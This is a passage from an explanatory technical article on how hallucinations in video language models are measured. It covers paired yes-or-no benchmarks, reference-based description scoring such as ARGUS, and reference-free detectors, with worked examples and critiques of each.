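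Pairing also exposes a model's tendency to say no too readily. Wang and colleagues tried a prompting method in which the model describes the video and explains its first answer before giving a final one. They applied it to a version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video that had already undergone preference training. On the altered questions about facts that are true but absent from the video, accuracy rose from 41 to 72 percent. However, accuracy on the basic questions fell from 62.5 to 28.5 percent, and the paired score fell from 14 to 11. Most of the apparent improvement on the altered questions came from the model saying no more often.

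If a model understood some clips well and others badly, its right answers would cluster in the same pairs, and its paired score would exceed the product of its two separate scores. The people whom Wang and colleagues tested show this pattern. They got 90 percent of basic questions and 88.8 percent of altered ones right, which gives a product of about 80 percent, but they got both questions right in 85 percent of pairs. All five systems that Gong and colleagues tested score slightly below the product, probably because a model's answer depends partly on something the two questions share, such as the topic, which pushes it toward the same answer both times.

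### Similar clips, rare events and ranked captions

*VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) pairs clips as well as questions. An image encoder trained with captions rates the two clips in a pair as nearly the same, but an encoder trained on images alone rates them as different. The clips might show different actions in the same setting. The model must say whether a given action is the main one, both for the clip that shows it and for the other clip, and must get both right. A multiple-choice version offers four actions, including the one from the other clip. Other questions cover the order of actions and changes of scene. The set has 5,002 videos and 9,295 questions.

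*EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) includes videos of unusual events in familiar settings. In one of its 400 videos, a woman on a paddle board falls into the water. In another, people stand in the traffic lane while a car drives over the crosswalk. Three annotators had to agree that an event was unusual, and the researchers blurred any printed captions that might reveal it. Other videos show ordinary events, and the questions about them name a different ordinary event that didn't happen. Models also describe the videos of unusual events in their own words, and GPT-4o grades each description as correct or incorrect.

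Because EventHallusion's yes-or-no questions are not paired, the test can reward a bias toward answering no. For ordinary videos and those that show a rare event throughout, the question always names something that didn't happen, so the right answer is always no. These questions make up slightly more than half of the yes-or-no part, and a model that always said no would score above 50 percent on that part without looking at the videos.

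Choong, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *VidHal*, replaced yes and no with degrees of error. Each of their 1,000 videos comes with three captions: one correct, one slightly wrong and one badly wrong. The model either picks the best caption or ranks all three. For a ranking, the correct caption is worth 3 points, the slightly wrong one 2 and the badly wrong one 1. If r_j is the value of the caption in position j, the ranking's raw score is

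DCG = Σ r_j / log(j + 1).

Choong and colleagues then rescale the result so that the perfect order scores 1 and the reverse order scores 0. Swapping the two wrong captions gives a score of about 0.87, while putting the slightly wrong caption ahead of the correct one gives 0.63. Random ordering averages about 0.5.

GPT-4o wrote VidHal's captions, so their order of severity needed checking. In a sample of 100 videos, the order matched the majority view of human annotators 87 percent of the time. Very high ranking scores would therefore be hard to interpret, since people would not always produce the expected order.

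### Scores that disagree

GPT-4o is an old model, but it has scores on all four tests, so it is useful for comparing them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is more recent and appears in many 2026 papers.

| Test and task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoHallucer, both questions right | 25% | 53.3% | 49.6–52.0% | 85% |
| VidHalluc, yes or no, both clips right | 25% | 81.15% | – | 95.14% |
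| VidHalluc, multiple choice | 25% | 90.95% | – | 93.29% |
| EventHallusion, yes or no | 50% | 91.93% | – | – |
| VidHal, best of three captions | 33% | 77.2% | 76.0% | – |
| ELV-Halluc, both questions right | 25% | – | 14.2% | – |

The same model gets about half the items right on one test and more than 90% on another. Two of these tasks are near their ceiling, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out. In 2024, GPT-4o was already within three points of the human score on VidHalluc's multiple-choice questions, and Huang and colleagues list its score on EventHallusion as the best reported. VideoHallucer leaves more room for improvement, but its human score comes from only three people, whose scores agreed moderately.

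Of the 2025 models that Choong and colleagues tested on VidHal, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, both picking the right caption 81.4 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 77.7 percent. Size did not help the open models much. Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters scored 74.0 percent, slightly less than the version with seven billion.

Recent VideoHallucer scores come mostly from small open models. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports baseline scores of 46.51 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 51.96 percent for the 7B version. Gong and colleagues' systems scored between 39.08 and 49.58 percent. Neither group tested a leading commercial model, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the strongest models now perform.

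Scores for the same model on the same test vary from paper to paper. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 2.4 points higher on VideoHallucer in Cai and colleagues' runs than in Gong and colleagues'. Video-LLaVA scored 17.8 percent in the original paper and 27.93 percent in Cai and colleagues' runs, perhaps because of different frames or prompts. A gain of a few points therefore means little unless the same group ran both versions of the model under the same settings. Scoring rules also differ. On EventHallusion, Cai and colleagues' 49.23 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 91.93 percent, because their figure combines the yes-or-no questions with the much harder descriptions.

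The format of a question can affect a model's score more than the choice of model does. LLaVA-NeXT-Video with 34 billion parameters got 26.60 percent on VidHalluc's yes-or-no questions and 77.57 percent on its multiple-choice questions about the same actions. Li and colleagues suggest that seeing the alternatives side by side helps a model tell similar actions apart. On VidHal, an open model called LongVU scored 0.453 when it had to rank three captions at once, slightly worse than random, and 0.846 when it compared them two at a time. LongVU could evidently tell the captions apart, so its low ranking score probably reflects trouble with the instructions.

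Low scores on ELV-Halluc are hard to interpret for a similar reason. All five systems in Gong and colleagues' comparison scored below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, and EVA scored 0.6 percent. A model could score that low by giving the same answer to both questions in a pair nearly every time. As Gong and colleagues point out, readers can't tell from the score alone whether the problem is in the model or the test.

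### Right answers without the video

Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025) raised several objections to tests of this kind in *ARGUS*, which introduced a test that scores whole descriptions against human-written ones. They gave GPT-4o a random subset of VideoHallucer's questions without the video. It got 32.52 percent of the pairs right, against 25 percent for coin-flipping. Overall, that is only modestly better than chance, but the baseline for a model with some common sense should be about a third.

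The leak is much worse on how-to questions with false additions. GPT-4o got 61.33 percent of these pairs right from the text alone, probably because an absurd cooking step is easy to reject without seeing the video. In Wang and colleagues' original results, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 48.5 percent with the video on the wider set of false additions, which also includes lectures. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is using the footage.

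Gong and colleagues found a similar problem in a different collection of 2,522 questions about long videos. They gave three systems either the whole video or a short clip from it. Accuracy was between 46.6 and 49.3 percent when the clip contained the evidence, and still between 27.2 and 30.7 percent when an equally short clip contained none. One of the systems, EVA, did no better with the whole video (27.0 percent) than with the irrelevant clip (27.2 percent). They also found that the video did not support between 42 and 65 percent of the systems' correct answers.

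### Verifying and describing

A model may also correctly identify a false statement when given one and still write false statements itself. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision-7B correctly confirmed that a clip contained one chameleon, but then described two.

EventHallusion includes both yes-or-no questions and description tasks. LLaVA-NeXT-Video answered 64.79 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but GPT-4o accepted only 6.29 percent of its descriptions. VILA, the best of the open models at describing, got 63.33 and 18.54 percent. Part of this gap comes from guessing, which helps with yes-or-no questions but hardly at all with descriptions. A description that leaves out the rare event would probably also fail, even if everything in it were true. Still, the gap is far too large for guessing alone to explain, and a model that recognizes that a question names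 the wrong event often fails to report the right one.

Rawal and colleagues tried to measure directly how a model's accuracy at verifying statements relates to hallucination in its descriptions. For 50 videos, they asked a model whether each line of its own description was true and compared its answers with existing labels. Verification accuracy had a correlation of −0.48 with the description's hallucination score, so descriptions tended to contain fewer errors when the model verified them more accurately. They interpret this as a moderate link, which means a model can still be good at one task and bad at the other.

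The real link may be even weaker than the correlation of −0.48 suggests, because yes-bias could account for part of that correlation. If a model called every line of its own descriptions true, its verifying accuracy would equal the share of lines that were true. The correlation would then be close to −1 even though the model had verified nothing. Estimating the effect of yes-bias would require knowing how often the model said "true".

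### Errors that nobody asked about

A fixed question can only detect the error it was written to test. VideoHallucer has about two questions per video on average, and EventHallusion has slightly fewer. In the invented description of the woman kneading dough, a pair of questions about the color of her apron would detect one error but miss the reversed order, the dancing man and the bread in the oven. Testing the order of events would take many questions, because a clip with four events has six pairs whose order a model could reverse, and each pair would need its own questions.

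The wrong answers also don't come from the model being tested. Annotators wrote VideoHallucer's altered questions, and GPT-4o wrote VidHal's false captions. Choong and colleagues acknowledge that such captions may not match the mistakes a given model tends to make. A model could reject all the wrong answers and still tend to make other mistakes that no question covers.

### The case for fixed questions

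Despite these problems, such tests are still worth using. Scoring an answer means comparing one word, so it requires no judge model or long human-written description. If two groups use the same frames, prompt and settings, they should get nearly the same result. A well-made pair of questions also isolates one kind of error. VideoHallucer's questions about order name the same two events and change only which came first, so a model that gets the pair wrong has a problem with order, or with that form of question, regardless of how it would describe the clip.

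Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions because, they argue, scores for descriptions change with the prompt and the length of the text, and a judge model may itself hallucinate. They also report that their scores correlate positively with those from description-based methods. Choong and colleagues concede that recognizing an error differs from making one, but argue that methods which raise scores on fixed questions also tend to reduce errors in free text. The studies they cite mostly concern still images, so they support this only indirectly for video. The argument also doesn't establish how much errors fall. A ten-point gain on VideoHallucer could come with a large drop in false statements, or with a small drop and a model that has learned to answer "no" more often.

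## How is a free-form description scored against a human-written one?

Researchers can catch errors that no question was written to test by letting a model describe a video in its own words and comparing the description with a reference caption, which people have written or checked. ARGUS (Rawal et al., International Conference on Computer Vision, 2025) compares the two sentence by sentence. It gives each model one score for hallucination and one for omission, and lower is better on both.

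### Labeling the sentences

A judge model, GPT-4o by default, receives the video model's description and the human-written caption, but not the video. It labels each sentence of the description as a summary, a visual description (a static detail such as a color) or a dynamic action (an event or a change). It then classifies the sentence as entailed by the caption (it must be true if the caption is), contradicted by the caption or undetermined. The judge also quotes the line of the caption that supports its verdict, if there is one.

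ARGUS counts a sentence as a hallucination if the human-written caption either contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. For example, if the caption mentions only "a person" cooking, the claim that the cook is a woman is undetermined.

Rawal and colleagues instruct the judge to be lenient in some cases. "Red" can match "reddish pink", and a model may call an airplane large even if the caption doesn't give its size. A sentence stating that something stayed the same or didn't happen also passes if the caption doesn't mention it, because the annotator would presumably have mentioned a change.

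### From labels to a score

ARGUS next pairs each sentence i of the description with a line j of the caption, at a cost C_ij:

- If the caption contradicts sentence i or leaves it undetermined, the cost is 1 for every line.
- If sentence i is an entailed summary or visual description, the cost is 0 for every line.
- If sentence i is an entailed action, the cost is 0 for the line that supports it and 1 for any other line.

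Actions need a particular line because the order of the lines stands in for the order of events in the video. Pairing an entailed action with line j adds a penalty of

π = λ · (number of earlier entailed actions paired with a line after j),

where λ is 0.1. Each pair of true actions in the wrong order therefore adds a tenth of a point, while a false sentence adds a full point.

The cheapest set of pairings comes from dynamic programming, a method that builds up a solution one sentence at a time:

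D(i, j) = C_ij + min_k [ D(i − 1, k) + π(A_{i−1,k}, j) ].

Here D(i, j) is the lowest total penalty for the first i sentences when sentence i is paired with line j, and A_{i−1,k} is the list of pairings already made. The penalty is usually lowest when every true action is paired with its own supporting line. The search matters when the judge has linked an action to a line far from its proper place, perhaps by confusing two similar events. If that link clashes with more than ten other actions, treating the sentence as false gives a lower total, because it adds a penalty of only 1. This limits how much one bad link can raise the score.

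Longer descriptions have more sentences that can be wrong, so the last step divides the total by the largest possible cost:

score = 100 · min_j D(n, j) / [ (n − d) + λ · d(d − 1)/2 ].

The description has n sentences, d of which are entailed actions. The denominator is one point for each of the other n − d sentences, plus the order penalty for listing all d actions in reverse.

### A worked example

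Suppose the reference caption for the clip of the woman kneading dough has three lines:

1. A woman in a blue apron washes her hands.
2. She kneads dough at a kitchen table.
3. A second woman puts a jar on the table.

A model describes the clip in four sentences:

| The model's sentence | Type | Verdict | Supporting line | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The woman's apron is blue." | Visual description | Entailed | 1 | 0 |
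| "She kneads dough." | Action | Entailed | 2 | 0 |
| "She washes her hands." | Action | Entailed | 1 | 0.1 |
| "A man dances behind her." | Action | Undetermined | None | 1 |

The total cost is 1.1. Two of the four sentences are entailed actions, so the largest possible cost is (4 − 2) + 0.1 · 1 = 2.1. The score is 1.1/2.1, or about 52 percent, although only one of the four sentences is false.

This happens because the denominator leaves out true actions, except for the small order term. The wrong order has little effect, since the score would still be 1/2.1, or about 48 percent, with the two actions in the right order. If both actions had been true visual descriptions instead, the score would have been 1/4, or 25 percent, the same as the share of false sentences. A description with only one false sentence and one true action scores 100 percent.

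The exaggeration shrinks as the number of actions grows, because the order term rises with the square of d. With one false sentence, one true visual description and ten true actions in the right order, the score is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, although only about 8 percent of the sentences are false. The two figures match only with 21 true actions. The descriptions that models wrote for ARGUS averaged 234 tokens, probably too short for that many actions, so an ARGUS score will usually be higher than the share of sentences judged false.

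For the omission score, the judge instead checks each line of the human caption against the model's description and counts a line as omitted if the description doesn't entail it. The same formula applies, with the same side effect. In the example, the model leaves out the second woman and her jar, which adds a penalty of 1, and the reversed actions add 0.1. The total of 1.1 is also the largest possible penalty, so the omission score is 100 percent even though the model covered two of the three lines. Such extreme scores are unlikely with real captions, which are much longer.

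### What ARGUS found

The 500 videos in ARGUS average 26.3 seconds, and their reference captions average 477 words. Rawal and colleagues tested 23 models, five of them commercial, mostly with 16 frames per video and the prompt "Describe the video in great detail." They ran the commercial models in February 2025, so the results don't cover current models.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination score, 41 percent. GPT-4o and its smaller version both scored about 44 percent, and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 48 percent. Scores for the open models ranged from 45 percent for a version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video with preference training to 80 percent for InternVL2 with four billion parameters. Without preference training, LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 59 percent. Rawal and colleagues describe the best result as up to 40 percent hallucinated content, but the share of false sentences was probably lower because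 of the score's denominator.

Most models omitted more than they hallucinated, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an omission score of about 60 percent. Models that hallucinated less also tended to omit less (correlation 0.65). Average description length correlated only weakly with hallucination (0.32) and hardly at all with omission (0.09). Differences between models on this test therefore seem to reflect ability more than a choice between short, safe descriptions and long, risky ones.

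A change to a single model can still reduce its hallucinations while increasing its omissions. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) used ARGUS to test a model that discarded 90 percent of its video tokens to reduce computation. With one method of choosing which tokens to discard, the model's hallucination score improved from 55.08 to 51.54 percent, but its omission score worsened from 73.30 to 79.01 percent.

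From weaker to stronger models, errors about actions fell faster than errors about static details. Some stronger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, made slightly more errors in summary sentences than some weaker ones, because they speculated about mood and motives.

Order penalties made up only about 1 to 4 percent of the cost. Rawal and colleagues explain that weak models describe few actions correctly, while strong ones mostly keep the true actions in order. But with λ at 0.1, a reversed pair of events adds a tenth as much to the total as a false sentence, so order errors would contribute little even if they were fairly common. ARGUS is therefore a poor measure of how often models get the sequence of events wrong.

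### More frames

Rawal and colleagues varied the number of frames from 2 to 64 on 50 of the videos. Omission fell for all five models they tested. The drop ranged from 1.78 points for SmolVLM2, a small open model, to 9.69 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Hallucination was less predictable. It fell by 10.02 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 12.38 points for SmolVLM2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved at first but got worse at 64 frames, and MiniCPM-V-2.6 got worse before returning to about where it started. Rawal and colleagues suggest that some models struggle to separate relevant from irrelevant details when given more frames, and rely on learned patterns instead. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and with 50 videos, some of the changes may be noise.

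### Would another judge agree?

GPT-4o is both the judge and one of the models being scored, so it might favor its own descriptions. To check, Rawal and colleagues repeated the scoring on 50 clips with DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 as judges. GPT-4o's ranking of the models correlated with the other judges' rankings at between 0.92 and 0.97. The lowest correlation between any two judges was 0.86.

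These correlations are good evidence that the choice of judge makes little difference to how the models rank. They don't show that the judges would give the same scores, because two judges can rank models identically even if one finds twice as many errors as the other.

They also don't remove another possible advantage for GPT-4o. Most of the reference captions come from an existing dataset, in which people corrected first drafts written by GPT-4o. If the corrected captions still emphasize the details that GPT-4o tends to include, its own descriptions will match them better, whichever model judges them.

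Rawal and colleagues also asked four models to describe the same 50 clips several times, with the same prompt and with different ones. The average scores varied little, with standard errors of about 2 to 3 points. The choice of videos and settings may matter more. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about 62 percent on these clips but below 50 percent on the full set. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is large for a random sample.

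Automated judging is cheap. In ARGUS, judging with GPT-4o costs about 1.2 cents per video. The 18,000 judgments of descriptions in *NOAH*, the test built from edited videos, cost about $240 with GPT-4o and $20 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

People who can see the video can check GPT-4o's verdicts more directly. Twenty-six graduate students reviewed an average of 3.54 clips each and agreed with 91.26 percent of the verdicts. They could see each verdict as they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree.

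In nearly all the disagreements, the judge reported a hallucination but the students found the sentence true. These cases made up about 8 percent of all sentences, and most were visual descriptions. Sentences that the judge accepted and the students rejected made up only 0.8 percent. If the judge marked 40 sentences in 100 as hallucinated and 8 of those were true, a fifth of the hallucinations it reported would be false alarms.

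### When the caption leaves something out

These false alarms have the same cause as those in the evaluation of video-SALMONN 2: annotators don't write down everything in a video.

About two-thirds of the errors in ARGUS are undetermined, and the rest contradict the caption. The undetermined errors include both fabrications and true details missing from the caption, so they may not support Rawal and colleagues' conclusion that models fabricate more than they contradict. The undetermined share rises as models improve, which could be because better models notice more details that the annotators left out.

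Rawal and colleagues argue that a strict test suits high-stakes uses because a sentence that passes is very likely true. That is a reasonable case for using it to check single sentences. But the score overstates how much a model hallucinates, probably most for models that include the most correct detail.

Oguz, Hamidullah and colleagues (2026), in *DualFact+*, measured the size of this problem in how-to videos about cooking and furniture making. They had Qwen2.5-VL caption short clips, and a language model split the captions into small facts. Some facts name a single element, such as the ingredient or the tool. Others link an action to its object or place, such as "add salt" or "add to the bowl". People then judged the same facts twice, once against the reference caption and once against the video:

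| Type of fact | Compared with | Correct | Hallucinated | Visible but irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single elements | Caption | 45.66% | 54.34% | – |
| Single elements | Video | 84.30% | 8.14% | 7.56% |
| Linked to an action | Caption | 21.55% | 78.45% | – |
| Linked to an action | Video | 60.34% | 21.55% | 18.10% |

More than half of the single elements looked invented when checked only against the caption, but fewer than one in ten did when checked against the video. This gap is much larger than in ARGUS, probably because these captions are brief instructions such as "cut the tomatoes" rather than descriptions of several hundred words. A fuller caption evidently reduces the gap, but the ARGUS results suggest that even 477 words don't eliminate it.

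Oguz and colleagues also automated the check. When a fact didn't match the caption, they used an image model to look for the named thing in the video. If it was visible, they classed the error not as hallucination but as one of salience, meaning that the caption writer considered something else more relevant. Among errors about ingredients in the cooking videos, the share classed as hallucination fell from 34.57 to 16.89 percent. For objects in the furniture videos, it fell from 48.94 to 12.77 percent, but for tools in the same videos, it fell only from 39.98 to 37.04 percent.

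These drops are weaker evidence than the human judgments, because a caption can name a visible object and still be false. For example, Oguz and colleagues describe a clip in which someone cuts a cucumber near a lemon, and the caption says "cut the lemon." They class this as a salience error, and in Huang and colleagues' terms it is a distortion. The image model was also unreliable. It recognized only 59.95 percent of the objects it should have found and accepted about 17 percent of those that weren't there.

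Using a model to check facts against the video, instead of against the caption, can introduce the opposite bias. Oguz and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL for this task. It accepted 95.78 percent of the action-linked facts in the cooking captions, while the people in their study accepted 60.34 percent of such facts. They attribute the model's leniency to models' tendency to agree with each other, and the captions and verdicts here came from the same model family.

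The study covers two kinds of how-to video and one captioning model, so the exact percentages won't apply to other footage. The direction of the results will probably be the same, since any caption leaves things out.

### Smaller tasks for the judge

*OmniCapBench*, from October 2026, is designed to make the judge's task easier. In ARGUS, the judge has to read two long texts, match corresponding lines, work out who each pronoun refers to and decide which statements follow from others. In OmniCapBench, the video model has to write its description as a structured file with three lists. The first gives each person, object and place an identifier and a description. The second divides the video into camera shots, with start and end times and short descriptions of what happens. The third records speech and other sounds.

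Fixed rules then match much of the model's description to the reference, which has the same structure. They pair two shots if the time they share is at least 30 percent of the time they cover together. For example, a reference shot from 0 to 4 seconds and a model shot from 1 to 5 seconds share 3 of 5 seconds, or 60 percent, so they match. The rules match dialogue by its wording and other sounds by their timing. The judge pairs people and objects by their descriptions, and grades how well the contents of matched pieces agree.

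To find out how much the choice of judge matters, the developers scored the same outputs with three judges of increasing strength under three schemes:

| What the judge does | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades the whole text | 71.24 | 83.08 | 93.92 | 22.68 |
| Answers questions from the text | 61.17 | 53.49 | 56.57 | 7.68 |
| Compares small matched pieces | 56.82 | 58.24 | 57.60 | 1.42 |

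Changing the judge moved the whole-text score by almost 23 points, so whole-text scores from different judges aren't comparable. Under OmniCapBench's scheme, the score moved by less than 1.5 points. ARGUS's method is somewhere in between, since its judge reads both texts in full but gives a verdict on each sentence. Nobody has published a comparable test of how far ARGUS scores would move.

A stable score can still be inaccurate, because fixed rules repeat the same mistakes. To check accuracy, the developers chose 200 videos because older whole-text scores barely separated a stronger model from a weaker one on them. Their structured scores favored the stronger model by 70.6 to 29.4 on average, close to the 74.2 to 25.8 of a human audit. This supports the structured scores, but the choice of videos makes it an unfair test of the older ones.

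Structured matching also doesn't solve the problem of incomplete references. In one published example, the reference describes a person with a leaf blower who wears a plaid shirt, jeans and boots. Two Gemini models also described work gloves with orange accents, a detail they are unlikely to have hallucinated independently. The reference doesn't mention gloves, so under the grading instructions they count against precision. The developers acknowledge that true details outside the annotations earn no credit, and that models from some of the families they tested drafted the references, which people then corrected.

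### The same person in the next shot

The benchmark's 786 videos are all under five minutes and contain an average of 14.5 shots each, so they can be used to test whether a model recognizes a person or object again after a cut. Cross-shot coreference consistency measures this by comparing the shots in which an identifier appears in the model's output with those in which it appears in the reference. If a model calls a woman PERSON_1 in the first shot and PERSON_3 when she returns, its score falls, even if it describes her correctly both times.

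Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but scored only 37.81 out of 100, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.43. No open model reached 12. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.70 for finding the people and objects, so it evidently recognizes most of them but often fails to keep track of them. Longer videos were harder, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's score falling from 38.41 on videos under a minute to 23.21 on those of three to five minutes.

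This kind of failure could lead a model to say that the woman kneading dough put down the jar. But a low score doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary descriptions, because a model also loses points for shots it misses or divides differently, and for inconsistent labels that would never appear in prose.

The developers tried scoring prose by letting Gemini 3.1 Pro write freely and having a language model that couldn't see the video convert the text into the required lists. The consistency score fell from 34.43 to 5.20. They conclude that the free-form description never contained the missing links between shots. That may explain much of the drop, but some of it could come from the conversion, since prose often leaves the reader to infer that "the woman" in one sentence is the woman from three sentences earlier.

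## How can a description be checked when there is no reference?

When someone asks a model to describe a home video, there is no reference caption to compare the answer with. A detector has to use the footage or the behavior of the model that wrote the answer. Existing detectors range from those that give a whole caption one score to those that label each phrase as correct or not. Nearly all of them rely on other neural networks, which can also misread the video.

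### Matching words to frames

The simplest detectors measure how closely a caption matches the frames. *EMScore* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) does this with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector, and the vectors of an image and a caption that fits it point in similar directions.

EMScore takes the frames and the caption as input. Let v_t be the vector of frame t (out of T frames), w_k the vector of word k (out of K words), V the average of the frame vectors and X the vector of the whole caption. All of them are scaled to length 1, so the dot product of two vectors measures their similarity. Then

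P = (1/K) Σ_k max_t (w_k · v_t),

R = (1/T) Σ_t max_k (w_k · v_t),

EMScore = ½ [ X · V + 2PR / (P + R) ].

P matches each word with the frame that suits it best, so a word that suits no frame lowers the score. R matches each frame with the word that suits it best, so it drops when the caption leaves out part of the video. The full version gives less weight to common words such as "the", which don't correspond to anything visible.

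In one example, teenagers play badminton in a gym. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated a correct caption at 0.830 and one that said they were "playing ball and different games" at 0.500. EMScore gave the two captions 0.710 and 0.513. METEOR, an older measure that compares a caption's wording with reference captions, scored the wrong caption higher, at 0.548 to 0.358, partly because the word "games" appears in a reference.

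Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023), in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, kept this way of scoring videos but retrained CLIP's last step, which produces the vectors. They argued that text scraped from the web is a poor model of a good caption, so they used a cleaner collection of more than 120,000 images with human captions. They used one model to write an extra caption for each image and another to generate an extra image for each caption. They then trained CLIP to bring the vectors of matching images and captions closer together, giving less weight to the machine-made pairs. The resulting score, PAC-S, had a rank correlation of 0.539 with expert ratings of image captions, compared with 0.511 for a score based on the original CLIP.

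Neither method takes the order of the frames into account, because an average and a maximum are the same in any order. A caption therefore gets exactly the same score for a video and for the same video played backwards. If a description reverses the washing and the kneading in the clip of the woman making dough, the calculation uses nothing from the frames that shows which came first. PAC-S can't have learned about movement from its extra training, which used only still images. Both methods also output a single number, so the user has to choose a cutoff and still doesn't know which statement is wrong.

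### Training a model to judge support

A video language model receives its frames in order, so it could in principle learn to notice a reversal. Owl-Con is an example. As Chen and colleagues describe it, it is a version of the model mPLUG-Owl-Video, fine-tuned on a dataset called VideoCon to decide whether a video supports a text. Its input is the video and the text, and its output is a score for the text as a whole. A common way to get such a score from a model that answers yes or no is to compare the probabilities it gives to the two words:

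s = p(yes) / [ p(yes) + p(no) ].

This task is entailment with a video in place of the first text. A detector trained for it has the advantage of learning from examples of unsupported text instead of relying on general similarity. But what it detects also depends on the kinds of error in its training data. Chen and colleagues list Owl-Con as covering six of their eight error types, leaving out category and camera errors.

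The other weakness is that Owl-Con gives the whole description a single score. If one of a description's ten claims is false, the video strictly doesn't support the text, but a reader would want to keep the other nine. A middling score could mean that one claim is certainly false or that the model is uncertain about all of them. Owl-Con might therefore work better on short statements than on long descriptions, which is a reason to split a description into shorter statements before scoring it.

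### Checking one claim at a time

Jing, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *FIFA*, do this with a language model and a separate video model that acts as the verifier. The input is the video, the answer and, if there was one, the user's question. The method then works as follows:

1. The language model lists the facts in the answer: things, their attributes, actions and other relations, and features of the whole scene. Its instructions tell it to leave out opinion and analysis.
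2. It combines some of these into larger facts about an event, such as "a sad person runs out of a green door."
3. It turns every fact into a yes-or-no question and records which questions depend on which others.
4. The verifier answers the questions from the video.

Checking the larger facts in step 2 catches errors that checking only the smaller facts would miss. For example, if a video shows one person in red clothes and another in a blue hat, a description might say that there are two people and that one of them wears both. "There are two people," "one person wears red clothes" and "one person wears a blue hat" are all true, but the combined fact, that the same person wears both, is false.

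The dependencies deal with a different problem. If there is no dog in the video, then "the dog is white" can't be right, even if the verifier says yes to it. Let a_i be the verifier's answer about fact i, let s_j be 1 if the answer about fact j was yes and 0 otherwise, and let D(i) be the set of facts on which i depends. The score for fact i, and the score for the whole answer, are

ŝ_i = 1[a_i = yes] · ∏_{j ∈ D(i)} s_j,

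FIFA = (1/n) Σ_i ŝ_i.

Leaving aside combined facts, the sentence "A woman kneads dough while a man in a hat dances" contains six simple ones: there is a woman, there is dough, she kneads it, there is a man, he wears a hat, and he dances. If the verifier correctly answers no about the man but wrongly answers yes about his hat and his dancing, a plain average gives 5/6, or 83 percent. With the dependencies applied, the hat and the dancing also score zero because they depend on the man, so the result is 3/6, or 50 percent.

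A mistaken no about the woman would also lead the system to reject the true claim that she kneads dough. The results therefore depend heavily on the verifier, which is the weakest part of the system. When people checked the questions for video descriptions against facts they had written down themselves, precision and recall were both about 95 percent. But the best verifier that Jing and colleagues tried, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, answered only 80.11 percent of 714 questions about the videos correctly. If it judged each claim correctly with that probability, independently of the others, it would accept every claim in a description with ten true claims only about 11 percent of the time.

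The average of many verdicts can be useful even when individual verdicts are poor. People rated 60 samples of video-to-text output for faithfulness from 1 to 5, and FIFA's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with their ratings. METEOR, which uses references, reached 0.46, and a CLIP-based score that compares only whole captions and pictures reached 0.05. The descriptions came from two early models, Video-LLaVA and Video-LLaMA, so it is unclear how well FIFA would rank the subtler errors of current models. FIFA also ignores omissions because it measures only precision.

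*Dr.V* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses specialized tools instead of a single verifier. Its system, Dr.V-Agent, takes the video, the question and the answer, and GPT-4o extracts the objects, events and causal claims that need checking. For objects, two detection programs search the frames, and the system keeps the area where their boxes overlap and averages the times they report. For events, two other models look for the stretch of video in which each one occurs, so that the system can check their order. For causal claims, two video language models describe the relevant stretch in detail. DeepSeek R1, a language model trained to reason at length, then compares these results with the original answer. The system sends a report with locations, times and suggestions to the model that gave the answer, so that it can revise it.

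Such a report is more useful to a person than a score alone because it shows where to look, but it can also go wrong in more ways. If one of the two detection programs misses a small object, their boxes don't overlap, and a real object may seem absent. If the programs find the same object at different moments, say at 2 and 10 seconds, the average is 6 seconds, when the object might be out of view.

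Luo and colleagues tested the system mainly by measuring whether answers improved after feedback. On their own benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 77.29 to 88.36 percent and Qwen2-VL's from 72.67 to 82.64 percent. For GPT-4o, the gain was 14 points on questions about objects but less than 8 on the order of events and less than 6 on actions. These gains show that the feedback contained helpful information, but not how often the system's diagnosis was right, since a model could correct its answer from the list of objects and times even if the diagnosis was wrong.

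### Marking the wrong phrase

A reader may also need to know which words within a claim are wrong. If a caption says that a man plays the drums in a school, and the video shows a woman drumming in a place the viewer can't identify, then "man" and "in a school" are wrong and the rest is correct. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (Nakada, Saito and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset and a method for marking such words.

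Two models, VideoLLaMA and VideoChat, each described 2,000 clips from two existing collections, using one sentence per clip. Annotators decided which of the 4,000 captions contained a hallucination, marked the hallucinated words, and corrected them with as few changes as possible. The resulting HLVC-Dataset has 1,167 captions with at least one marked error. The errors include both words that conflict with the video and words that the video can't confirm, such as the school.

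Nakada and colleagues needed many more examples than that to train a detector. They had VideoLLaMA3 caption half a million other videos, kept the 10,000 captions that best matched their videos by an automatic measure, and used Llama 3.3, a text model, to insert errors. Because the location of each inserted error was known, a program could mark the errors without human help. They then trained five video language models to copy a caption and put tags around its false words.

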